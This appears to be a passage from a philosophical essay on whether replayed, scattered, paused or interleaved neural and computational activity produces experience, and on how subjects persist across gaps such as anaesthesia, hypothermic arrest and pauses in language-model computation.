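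Requiring the neurons to be causally connected stops the slide for a better reason. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, points out that in the original brain, neuron B might not have fired if neuron A hadn't. With a cartridge triggering it, B fires whether or not A does. For a functionalist, a neuron's place in a pattern depends on its causal role, so the scattered neurons don't have the original pattern of activity. The neurons in the crowd don't have it either, because A's stand-in fires 5 milliseconds before B's but does nothing to make it fire.

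The scientists keep asking how a neuron could know whether the others were nearby or active. But a neuron can't detect that it is part of an experience either. If nothing matters except what a single neuron can detect, then the other neurons don't matter, which is close to what the first Spoilar concluded.

### Taking turns on different days

The two hemispheres in the story are a less extreme case because the neurons within each half still affect one another, so each half might have an experience of its own. Suppose the left half controls speech and describes the pond on Monday, and the right half is due to run on Tuesday. The left half would use the same words even if the right half never ran, so its report is no evidence that the two halves ever shared an experience.

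The laboratories could run the halves on different days without cutting the causal link. Suppose signals normally take 10 milliseconds to cross between hemispheres. Nothing in one half can affect the other sooner than that, so each can run for 10 milliseconds on its own. The left half runs on Monday and the right half on Tuesday, and each then stays frozen until its next turn. The laboratories store each half's signals and deliver them to the other half at the right point in its activity. One second of brain activity would take 100 turns for each half, or 200 days.

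If the left half did something different, the right half would respond to it, just as in an intact brain. The experience could survive even though the two halves never fired on the same day if it requires only the right pattern of influence, but not if the halves must be active at the same time by an outside clock. Maudlin imagines a stranger case, a computer that carries out one step every 1,000 years and spends 999 of those years with its parts scattered. He finds it very odd that such a machine might be conscious, but can't turn that into a rational objection.

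### Replaying a brain's activity

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, updated Zuboff's story with methods based on existing laboratory techniques. They imagine recording every spike in a person's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then manipulate the brain in three steps, and ask after each whether she would still experience green:

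1. They play the recording back into every neuron with a voltage clamp, an amplifier that injects whatever current is needed to hold a neuron at a chosen voltage. The clamp overrides the neuron's other inputs.
2. They use light to block transmission at all the synapses in the brain, while the replay continues.
3. They cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and replay the activity in both parts.

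In all three steps, every neuron fires at the same times as before. The person also presses the button each time, because the clamp drives the neurons that send commands to the spinal cord and the experimenters leave their connections to it intact. But neuron *a* originally made neuron *b* fire, and now the clamp makes both fire.

If the experience stops at the first step, having the right neurons fire at the right times is not enough. If it continues, the neurons didn't need to influence one another, so it's hard to see why blocking the synapses would matter. Anyone who thinks it would must explain why events at synapses contribute to experience even when they don't affect firing. If the experience also survives the second step, it's unclear why cutting with a scalpel would end it when blocking every synapse did not. Enough further cuts would leave the neurons as scattered as those in Zuboff's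 thought experiment.

Gidon and colleagues consider where supporters of different theories would say that the experience stops.

| Theory | Where the experience would stop |
|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's theory, based on the firing of particular neurons | Nowhere |
| Recurrent processing theory | Nowhere |
| Workspace theory and higher-order theories | Nothing in the theories requires it to stop |
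| Electromagnetic field theories | Step 3, because moving the tissue changes the field |
| Integrated information theory | Step 1, because the neurons no longer influence one another |
| John Searle's biological naturalism | Unclear, because Searle doesn't specify which biological processes matter |

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in it. Gidon and colleagues also discuss their own theory, which concerns how feedback reaches the cell bodies of large cortical neurons. They admit that this theory doesn't settle whether the person would be conscious.

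Gidon and colleagues' reading of workspace theory is doubtful, because no system uses the information it receives during the replay. If the members of a committee read aloud from the transcript of an earlier meeting, they say the same words at the same times, but nobody answers anybody. A workspace theorist can say that the broadcast stops at the first step. Gidon and colleagues suspect that adding a causal requirement might be an ad hoc way to avoid scattered consciousness. But functionalism already includes this requirement, because functional organisation consists of causal relations.

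Supporters of recurrent processing theory could likewise say that feedback has to affect the neurons it reaches. Field theorists might stop earlier than the table suggests, because much of the brain's electric field comes from currents at synapses. Blocking the synapses in the second step would remove many of these currents even if every spike stayed the same.

Gidon and colleagues also ask why a brain should differ from a heart. If someone recorded the activity of every heart cell and replayed it, the heart would pump blood even if its cells no longer affected one another. But a chess computer that replays an old game moves the pieces correctly without working out what to play. The comparison with the heart helps only if consciousness is more like pumping blood than like working out chess moves.

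They call the replay a plausible and decisive way to find out whether experience depends on neural activity or on cause and effect. In practice it would not be decisive, because the person would press the button whether or not she had the experience. Asking her afterwards might not help, since the replayed spikes in the first step could change her synapses as the original spikes did and leave the same memory.

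### An amplifier that does nothing

The replay in the first step has a large effect on the brain, because the clamp controls every neuron. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) describes a version in which the replay has no effect on the neurons' activity.

Gidon and colleagues simulated a "visual cortex" of five neurons arranged in a ring, each receiving signals from the three before it. Two input cells connected the ring to an artificial eye. Green light turned on both input cells, and all five neurons fired. Red light turned on only one input cell, and a single neuron fired. They recorded the response to green light and replayed it with a simulated voltage clamp, which compared each neuron's voltage with the recording and injected current only when the two differed.

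| Light | Clamp | Neurons that fire | Current from the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | All five | None |
| Green | On | All five | None |
| Red | Off | One | None |
| Red | On | All five | Replaces the missing input |

In the first two rows, the neurons make one another fire in exactly the same way. But the two cases differ in counterfactual structure, meaning what would have happened had the inputs or states been different. Red light would have changed the response only with the clamp off.

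Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". They argue that, on the usual functionalist view, the neurons' possible responses are part of the computation, so switching on the clamp changes the computation and might change or abolish the experience, even though the brain's activity stays the same. They don't claim that five neurons are conscious, and they invite readers to substitute any computation they consider sufficient for consciousness.

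A functionalist could reply that the brain keeps its organisation while the clamp is idle. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if dropped. Similarly, the neurons could still be disposed to respond differently to red, even though the clamp would prevent that response. Gidon and colleagues count the clamp as part of the computing system, because some of the system's states become unreachable when it is on. But the brain and the brain plus the clamp are different systems, and the functionalist can say that only the brain's organisation matters.

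They compare the clamp to a device that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined in 1969. The device would force a man called Jones to commit an immoral act if he changed his mind, but he does it on his own and the device never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. If unused alternatives don't matter for responsibility, they might not matter for experience either. But the cases could differ, since responsibility may depend on why someone acted, while experience may depend on something else.

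### Maudlin's lazy machine

Maudlin had raised the same problem for computers. He supposed that running a certain program produces a toothache, and asked how little a machine could do while still running it.

He begins with Klara, a clockwork computer that stores data in a row of water troughs, each either full (1) or empty (0). For a particular starting arrangement, we can work out which troughs Klara will visit and what it will do to each. We can then put the troughs in that order and build a simple arm that moves from left to right, filling and emptying the right ones. The arm makes the same changes as Klara, but it isn't computing anything, because it would make the same movements whatever was in the troughs.

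To restore the missing alternatives, Maudlin adds many copies of Klara, each stopped at a different stage of the program. A chain connects a float in each trough to one copy. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move and start the copy, which would stop the arm and take over. With the original arrangement, no float moves, so every copy stays still. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia.

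Olympia creates a conflict between three claims:

1. Any machine that runs the right program on the right data has the experience.
2. A machine can have the experience only if it is carrying out a nontrivial computation.
3. If two systems have the same physical activity throughout a period, they have the same experiences during it.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm alone doesn't. But the same physical activity occurs in both cases, so the third claim implies that either both have a toothache or neither does. A computational functionalist has to reject at least one of the three claims.

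Maudlin gives up the first. He points out that someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each stationary copy, where it would touch nothing but jam the gears if they moved. Olympia would no longer be running the program, so on the computational view it would lose its toothache, although nothing it did had changed. Maudlin rejects the reply that a change in what could happen is itself a change in physical activity. He gives the example of a pinball machine, where removing pins that the ball never comes near changes where other balls would go, but not the motion of this one.

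He applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose two recordings of someone's brain show exactly the same firing, but a synapse that played no part in that activity was cut between the two recordings. A computational functionalist would have to accept that the person might have been conscious only the first time.

The third claim is plausible but disputable. According to integrated information theory, experience depends on what a system's parts could do, including parts that are inactive. Campero and colleagues report Colin Klein's argument against such views, which is that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking processes that would otherwise have occurred, not ones that would have stayed idle. This is suggestive, but drugs that change what neurons do also change what they could do, so it is hard to tell from the drugs' effects which of the two matters for experience.

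### Does a rock run every program?

If computational functionalists drop the requirement about alternatives, they also face Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, carries out every simple program. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains the argument with a program that alternates between two states, A and B.

We can divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute periods. The rock is always changing slightly, so its complete physical state never repeats. If we call all its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and all those in the second, fourth and sixth "B", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA. Different labels would give a different sequence, so if going through the right sequence were enough for a mind, a rock would have every kind of mind. The second Spoilar's crowd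 is similar, because we can choose which firing counts as which part of the pattern.

Chalmers replies that the rock reproduces only one run of the program. The rock carries out the program only if it would move to the correct next state from any state, including those it never reaches. Slightly different conditions could have sent Putnam's rock into a state with no label.

This requirement isn't strong enough by itself. Chalmers shows that an object containing a reliable clock and an adjustable dial could satisfy it for any program that takes no inputs. He therefore adds inputs and requires separate parts of the object to correspond to separate parts of the computation and to influence one another in the right ways. Neither a rock nor a recording meets these conditions. Chalmers says that "a videotape of my life" could go through the same states without being a cognitive system.

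*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) relies only on a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the steps of one run of a program. If alternatives that never occur can't affect experience, one run should be enough for it. Chalmers has to insist that these alternatives do matter, which leads back to Maudlin's Olympia argument. He says that argument needs a detailed treatment of its own. Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, notes that Maudlin already assumes a requirement about alternatives can rule out the claim that a rock runs the program, so answering Putnam doesn't answer Maudlin.

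Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes a solution in which computing consists of changes in the active material as it exercises its own dispositions. On this account, idle machinery isn't part of the computation, and a system can run a program on some inputs even if it couldn't run it on all of them. Jamming the stationary copies would therefore not change what Olympia was computing. *Conscious Computations* similarly argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the computations a machine actually performs.

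Klein's approach also sensibly suggests that the computation continues while the light is green and the clamp is idle, because the neurons still respond to one another. The computation stops when the clamp overrides them. The approach still has to distinguish a system that responds to its inputs from one that merely passes through the right sequence of states, like Maudlin's arm. Otherwise, a replay would also count as a computation.

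### The cost of each answer

In the replay, the neurons fire at the same times as before but no longer influence one another. When the two halves take turns, the neurons still influence one another, but the halves fire on different days. These two cases distinguish four views about what experience requires.

| What matters in itself | Experience during replay? | Experience when halves take turns? | Main cost |
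|---|---|---|---|
| Timing alone | Yes | No | Any large crowd has every experience |
| Causation alone | No | Yes | One second of experience could take 200 days |
| Both | No | No | Timing must matter beyond its effects on neurons |
| Neither | Depends on what else matters | Depends on what else matters | Something else must exclude the crowd |

A field theorist could choose the last answer and say that only the field matters. Someone who thinks the right types of neuron only need to fire at some time could also choose it, but would have to accept the first Spoilar's conclusion.

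The view that only causation matters has the most tolerable implication. It allows one second of experience to take 200 days, which is strange but doesn't undermine the evidence for believing in brains. People who hold this view still have to decide whether it matters what would have happened under other conditions. If it does, an idle clamp or an untouched piece of metal might remove an experience. If only actual influences matter, computational functionalists need something like Klein's account of what a computation is.

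Timing still matters under this answer, because each half has to receive the other's signals at the right point in its own activity. Otherwise some neurons would fail to fire, like the two-input neuron when its inputs came too far apart. Someone who thinks that both timing and causation matter has to explain why the halves must also run on the same day, even though every neuron would receive the same inputs and respond the same way if they ran on different days.

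## Does a pause or an interruption break a stream of experience?

When the two hemispheres took turns on different days, each spent most of the 200 days frozen. Nobody has stopped a living brain in mid-thought and restarted it, but people probably have no experience for part of most nights, and surgeons sometimes cool patients until the electrical activity of the cortex disappears. These gaps raise three questions about the persistence of the subject:

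- Does any experience occur during the gap?
- Do the experiences before and after it belong to one stream?
- Do they belong to one subject?

A person could have one stream of experience before a gap, no experience during it, and a separate stream after it, and still be the same subject. Most people believe something like this about dreamless sleep.

### How experiences join into a stream

In *The Phenomenal Self*, the philosopher Barry Dainton explains streams of experience in terms of co-consciousness, the relation between experiences that someone has together. *Co-consciousness*, a review of an earlier book by Dainton, gives the example of feeling a pain in one's foot while listening to music.

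The relation also holds over short stretches of time. Suppose someone hears the notes C, D and E in quick succession, and a single experience can include only two notes. The person hears C give way to D, and then D give way to E. They never experience C and E together, but the two experiences overlap because the same experience of D is part of both. On Dainton's account, such overlaps join brief experiences into a stream that can last all day.

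A subject seems to survive for as long as its stream of experience continues. It is natural to think that if all your memories vanished while you listened to a long note, you would still be there to hear it end. Dainton therefore considers continuity of experience a better guide to survival than memory or character. But dreamless sleep interrupts the stream, because the last experience at night and the first in the morning share no part. Uzgalis (2008) explains in *The Phenomenal Self*, a review of Dainton's book of that name, that Dainton concludes a subject can't just be an uninterrupted stream.

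Some philosophers avoid this bridging problem by accepting that subjects don't last. According to *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves* (Dainton, 2015), Galen Strawson thinks they exist for only a fraction of a second. Johan Gustafsson suggested in 2011 that the last experience before sleep could be co-conscious with the first one after it, as if there had been no gap. There is little evidence for this, though people may be too groggy on waking to notice. Others doubt that experience stops at all during sleep. In a classical Indian debate, some philosophers took the report "I slept peacefully" to be a memory of dreamless sleep, but people could also infer that they slept peacefully from feeling rested.

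### Keeping the capacity for experience

Dainton and Bayne, in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, argue that a subject can persist through a gap in experience because the capacity for experience remains. A dreamless sleeper experiences nothing but could be woken at any moment and start experiencing again. On their account, capacities belong to the same subject if they would produce co-conscious experiences when active. For example, your capacities to see and hear belong to the same subject while you sleep because, if you woke up, you would see and hear together.

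Uzgalis objects that many people may be capable of the same range of experiences, so the range can't determine which of two sleepers will wake up as you. Uzgalis argues that only causal links between the earlier and later states could determine this, but Dainton doesn't allow them to. Dainton's later article offers a partial answer, because it identifies a capacity partly by its physical basis, and two sleepers have different brains.

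But Dainton doesn't require the same neurons throughout. If exact duplicates rapidly replaced them, the subject would survive as long as the potential for continuous experience never lapsed. Dainton compares this to a railway's electrified rail, which can carry a voltage from one place to another whether it is one long piece or several short ones.

### Memory, brains and bodies

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), appealed to psychological connections such as memories, intentions and character traits. You may remember nothing from the age of five, but you remember much of yesterday, and yesterday you remembered much of the day before, and so on back. These connections also form a chain, but the brain stores them, so they can last through a night without experience. Parfit thought the connections matter more than identity. If a machine made two perfect copies of you and destroyed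 the original, then in his view both copies would have what matters in survival, although they couldn't both be you.

In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, Gustafsson argues that this account is implausible if the chain can run backwards as well as forwards in time. Each copy would then be connected to the other through the original, and would have the same kind of reason to care about the other's future as about its own. Requiring the chain to run only forwards avoids this, but Gustafsson finds problems with that version too.

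Other views require a continuing brain or body. The philosopher Derek Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, describes Peter Unger's view that you survive if the physical basis of your core mental capacities survives, even if you lose your memories and your personality changes. Animalists hold that each of us is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does.

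Dainton argues against animalism by imagining that non-biological devices replace your cells one by one while you remain conscious. According to Uzgalis, Dainton concludes that you would survive but would no longer be an animal. An animalist could reply that the stream continued but acquired a new subject. This reply is hard to believe but consistent, because the animalist never accepted that a continuous stream guarantees a continuing subject.

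### Forgetting under anaesthesia

Patients' lack of memory of general anaesthesia is weak evidence of a gap in experience. A muscle relaxant often keeps patients from moving during an operation, but doctors can use a cuff to keep the drug out of one forearm and then ask the patient to squeeze a hand. Some patients do so but later remember nothing of it, and they may well have been conscious at the time.

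Other patients don't respond, and deeper anaesthesia probably does abolish experience. Neurons still fire under deeper anaesthesia, but this shows only that the brain is working, and much of what a brain does, such as controlling breathing, needn't involve experience. Some people take the firing to mean that the stream of consciousness continues at a lower level, but *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* disputes arguments of this kind.

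### Stopping the cortex

Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest removes even this continuity. Surgeons use it mainly to repair the aorta, the body's largest artery, near the branches that supply the brain. They anaesthetise the patient, cool the blood with a heart-lung machine until the body reaches about 18–20°C, and then switch off its pump. As the brain cools, electrical activity at the scalp slows and then disappears, at a temperature that varies between patients.

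Most patients recover, but the risk of brain damage rises the longer the pump stays off. A flat recording from the scalp rules out the normal activity of a waking or dreaming cortex, though some neurons may still be firing.

The table shows whether the same subject would survive on each view, assuming that the patient has no experience while unconscious and recovers well.

| What the subject needs | General anaesthesia | Circulatory arrest |
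|---|---|---|
| An uninterrupted stream | No | No |
| A lasting capacity for experience | Yes | Depends on what counts as a capacity |
| Psychological connections | Yes | Yes |
| The same brain | Yes | Yes |
| The same living organism | Yes | Yes, if its life slows without ending |

Circulatory arrest is the hardest case for capacity theories. An anaesthetic stops the brain from exercising its capacity for experience, but a brain at 18°C with no blood supply couldn't produce an experience however strongly someone stimulated it, even though its structure is intact.

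Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, requires an intact capacity for consciousness at every moment, but counts an intervention as mere stimulation if it doesn't add, remove or significantly rearrange the parts responsible for consciousness. Rewarming a cold brain might count as mere stimulation, because the neurons and their connections stay in place. On this reading, the brain still has the capacity while cold, but lacks the conditions to exercise it.

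Dainton and Bayne also allow a subject to survive if its brain can regain the capacity for experience, as it might in a coma from which it can recover unaided. A cold brain without blood doesn't qualify if surgeons have to intervene, since it would die if left alone. It is strange that a subject's survival would depend on whether the heart-lung machine counts as outside help.

Dainton has considered requiring only that fairly minor changes would restore the capacity. A brain in circulatory arrest probably meets this requirement. But the looser the requirement, the less the capacity seems to explain. The structure of the brain clearly lasts through the operation, so one could appeal to that directly.

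### What recovery can show

Patients who recover well know their families and remember their lives before the operation. Doctors can test their memory and ask relatives whether their character has changed. Recovery is therefore good evidence that memory and character don't depend on uninterrupted electrical activity in the cortex, and that the brain stores them in a form that survives the cold, such as the strength of its synapses.

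When experience stops and the brain later recovers, a person's sincere report of "I'm back" is not evidence that the original subject has returned. If the original subject had ceased to exist and a new one had begun, the new subject would have the same memories and would sincerely say the same thing. Both hypotheses predict the same reports, so by Bayes' rule the reports don't change the odds between them. Solé (2007), in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, holds that a new self replaces the old one unless the stream of consciousness is continuous.

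A patient's sincere memories aren't enough to prove that the same subject woke up. Imagine that surgeons could scan the cold brain and build an exact copy of the patient. Both would wake up convinced that they had arrived at the hospital that morning, but they are two people, so at least one must be wrong. This doesn't show that the actual patient is a new subject, because a brain that stays in place may preserve something that a copy lacks.

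The same doubt arises even without a gap. A series of subjects, each lasting a second and passing its memories to the next, would produce the same reports as one lasting subject. Duncan argues that we can know directly that we persist through a brief experience, such as working out that 2 + 2 = 4. If this is right, we have better evidence that we persist within a stream than across a gap. Someone like Strawson would deny that we know this.

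Parfit would question whether the two hypotheses about the patient differ at all. If we know everything about the patient's brain, memories and experiences, there may be no further fact about whether the subject is the same. On this view, recovery preserves what matters, and the remaining question is which words to use.

Gottlieb (2021) argues in *Persistence Without Personhood* that continuous experience isn't enough to survive as the same person. Someone might keep having experiences throughout an illness that destroyed their memory and character, and so remain the same subject but not the same person.

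### A pause of a thousand years

Patients who undergo circulatory arrest are already under anaesthesia when cooling begins, so the arrest doesn't interrupt an experience halfway through. When their brains warm up, activity starts afresh from the surviving structure. A computer, by contrast, can store its exact state and resume from it. Campero and colleagues take their example of a thousand-year pause in the middle of an experience from Shiller, who also asks whether a machine that took a thousand years over each step would have experiences that came and went.

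A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) explains that the computer could stop for any length of time between tokens, or even partway through one, without changing the text. Any experience such a system had would not necessarily consist of isolated flashes, because predictions about later text also shape each step. Even an isolated state could represent a past and a future, much as a single percept might represent movement. The paper suggests that people might one day call such systems conscious without applying ideas about the flow of time to them.

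A functionalist who thinks only the order of states matters would say that the pause makes no difference, because the computation goes through the same states and none of them is changed by the interruption. On this view, the subject feels nothing during the pause because nothing is happening, and doesn't feel a jump afterwards because the next state is the one that would have followed anyway.

Functionalists who include relative spacing in the system's organisation have a harder choice because the pause, unlike uniform slowing, stretches one interval and leaves the others unchanged. They could say that this changes the organisation, and so perhaps the experience, or they could count only the time when the system is running. The second answer is more plausible, because an interval in which everything stops can't affect what happens later. The millennium-long steps are a case of uniform slowing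 if every process within a step slows equally, but each step contains a pause if the machine does its work quickly and then sits idle.

For a defender of continuity, whether a stream survives a pause depends on whether experiences can overlap across the gap. Suppose the machine stops halfway through the note D. If the two halves of D can still form one experience, the stream continues. Dainton points out that experiences can happen at the same moment without being co-conscious, or experienced together, so happening at the same time isn't what unites them. This doesn't show that experiences could be united across a thousand-year pause, but the account doesn't rule it out by definition. If a stream instead requires a process that never stops, it ends at the pause. The subject might still survive by keeping the capacity for experience, since pressing a button would start the machine again.

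A defender of causal connection would say that the stream can continue after the thousand-year pause because the state before the pause produces the state after it. This view differs from the functionalist's if the causal connection breaks. Dainton considers the remote possibility that a brain could vanish through random physical fluctuations and an exact duplicate appear by chance a moment later. A functionalist would expect the duplicate to have the same kind of experience as the original would have had. A defender of causal connection would deny that the duplicate continues the original's stream, however short the gap, because the original's last state didn't produce the duplicate's first.

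### Several computations on one processor

The processor can do other work during a pause. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, explains that chatbot companies share each processor among many customers because dedicating one to each would waste expensive equipment. A processor may work on many other requests while producing a single answer, and different machines may handle successive messages in the same conversation. Rethink Priorities compares the service to an agency of identical scriptwriters, any of whom may write your next line while adding words to other people's scripts.

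Suppose that one processor alternates between computations A and B, and that f is the rule that produces each new state. Then

next state of A = f(present state of A), and

next state of B = f(present state of B).

The work alternates between A and B, but A's calculation never uses B's state. If each computation would produce an experience when run alone, do the experiences merge, alternate within one subject, or belong to two subjects? The table compares the three views on both cases.

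| View | Thousand-year pause | Interleaved computations |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism based on order | No felt gap | Two experiences, each as it would be alone |
| Continuity | One stream only if experiences can overlap across the gap | Two streams if they can overlap across each other's turns, otherwise many fragments |
| Causal connection | One stream, because the stored state produces the next one | Two streams, because neither affects the other |

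If A's next state also depended on B's present state, and B's on A's, all three views would give a reason to count A and B as one system. Without this mutual dependence, it is hard to defend the claim that their experiences merge, because the merged experience would contain a combination of A and B that neither computation could use or report.

Two streams might still have only one subject if the subject is whatever has the capacity for experience and a single processor has that capacity. Tim Bayne and Mark Johnston have objected to capacity theories because they think a subject can have only one stream at a time. Dainton replies that one subject could have several. On that view, one processor could have both experiences without being aware of them together.

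In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) uses the literature on personal identity to set out two options. Either one cluster of processors can have many minds, or it can have at most one. Shiller considers both coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

The later article adds a reason to doubt that such minds would last. Shiller calls a system "enbrained" to the extent that particular pieces of hardware always carry out the same parts of its computation and serve no other system. Human brains are fairly enbrained, because the same circuits process vision or plan movements for years. Ordinary computers are not, because they keep moving data and reusing the same circuits for different jobs. If a subject lasts only as long as the physical basis of its experience, a computation that keeps changing hardware may have no lasting subject.

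Shiller doesn't commit to that conclusion either. Theories that tie survival to particular matter may be wrong, or a computation may remain the same computation when its hardware changes. A defender of causal connection could accept the second possibility, because each state still produces the next when the data moves to another machine. But if two machines received the same data, both would continue the computation, and the problem of duplicates would return.

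Shiller also imagines a biological version, in which volunteers lend their unused brain circuits to a shared computation while they sleep. It is hard to say whether the computation would have its own mind or the sleepers would experience any of it. If the computation left their synapses unchanged, they would wake with their memories and character intact, and they could not tell from these whether their brains had produced someone else's experience overnight.
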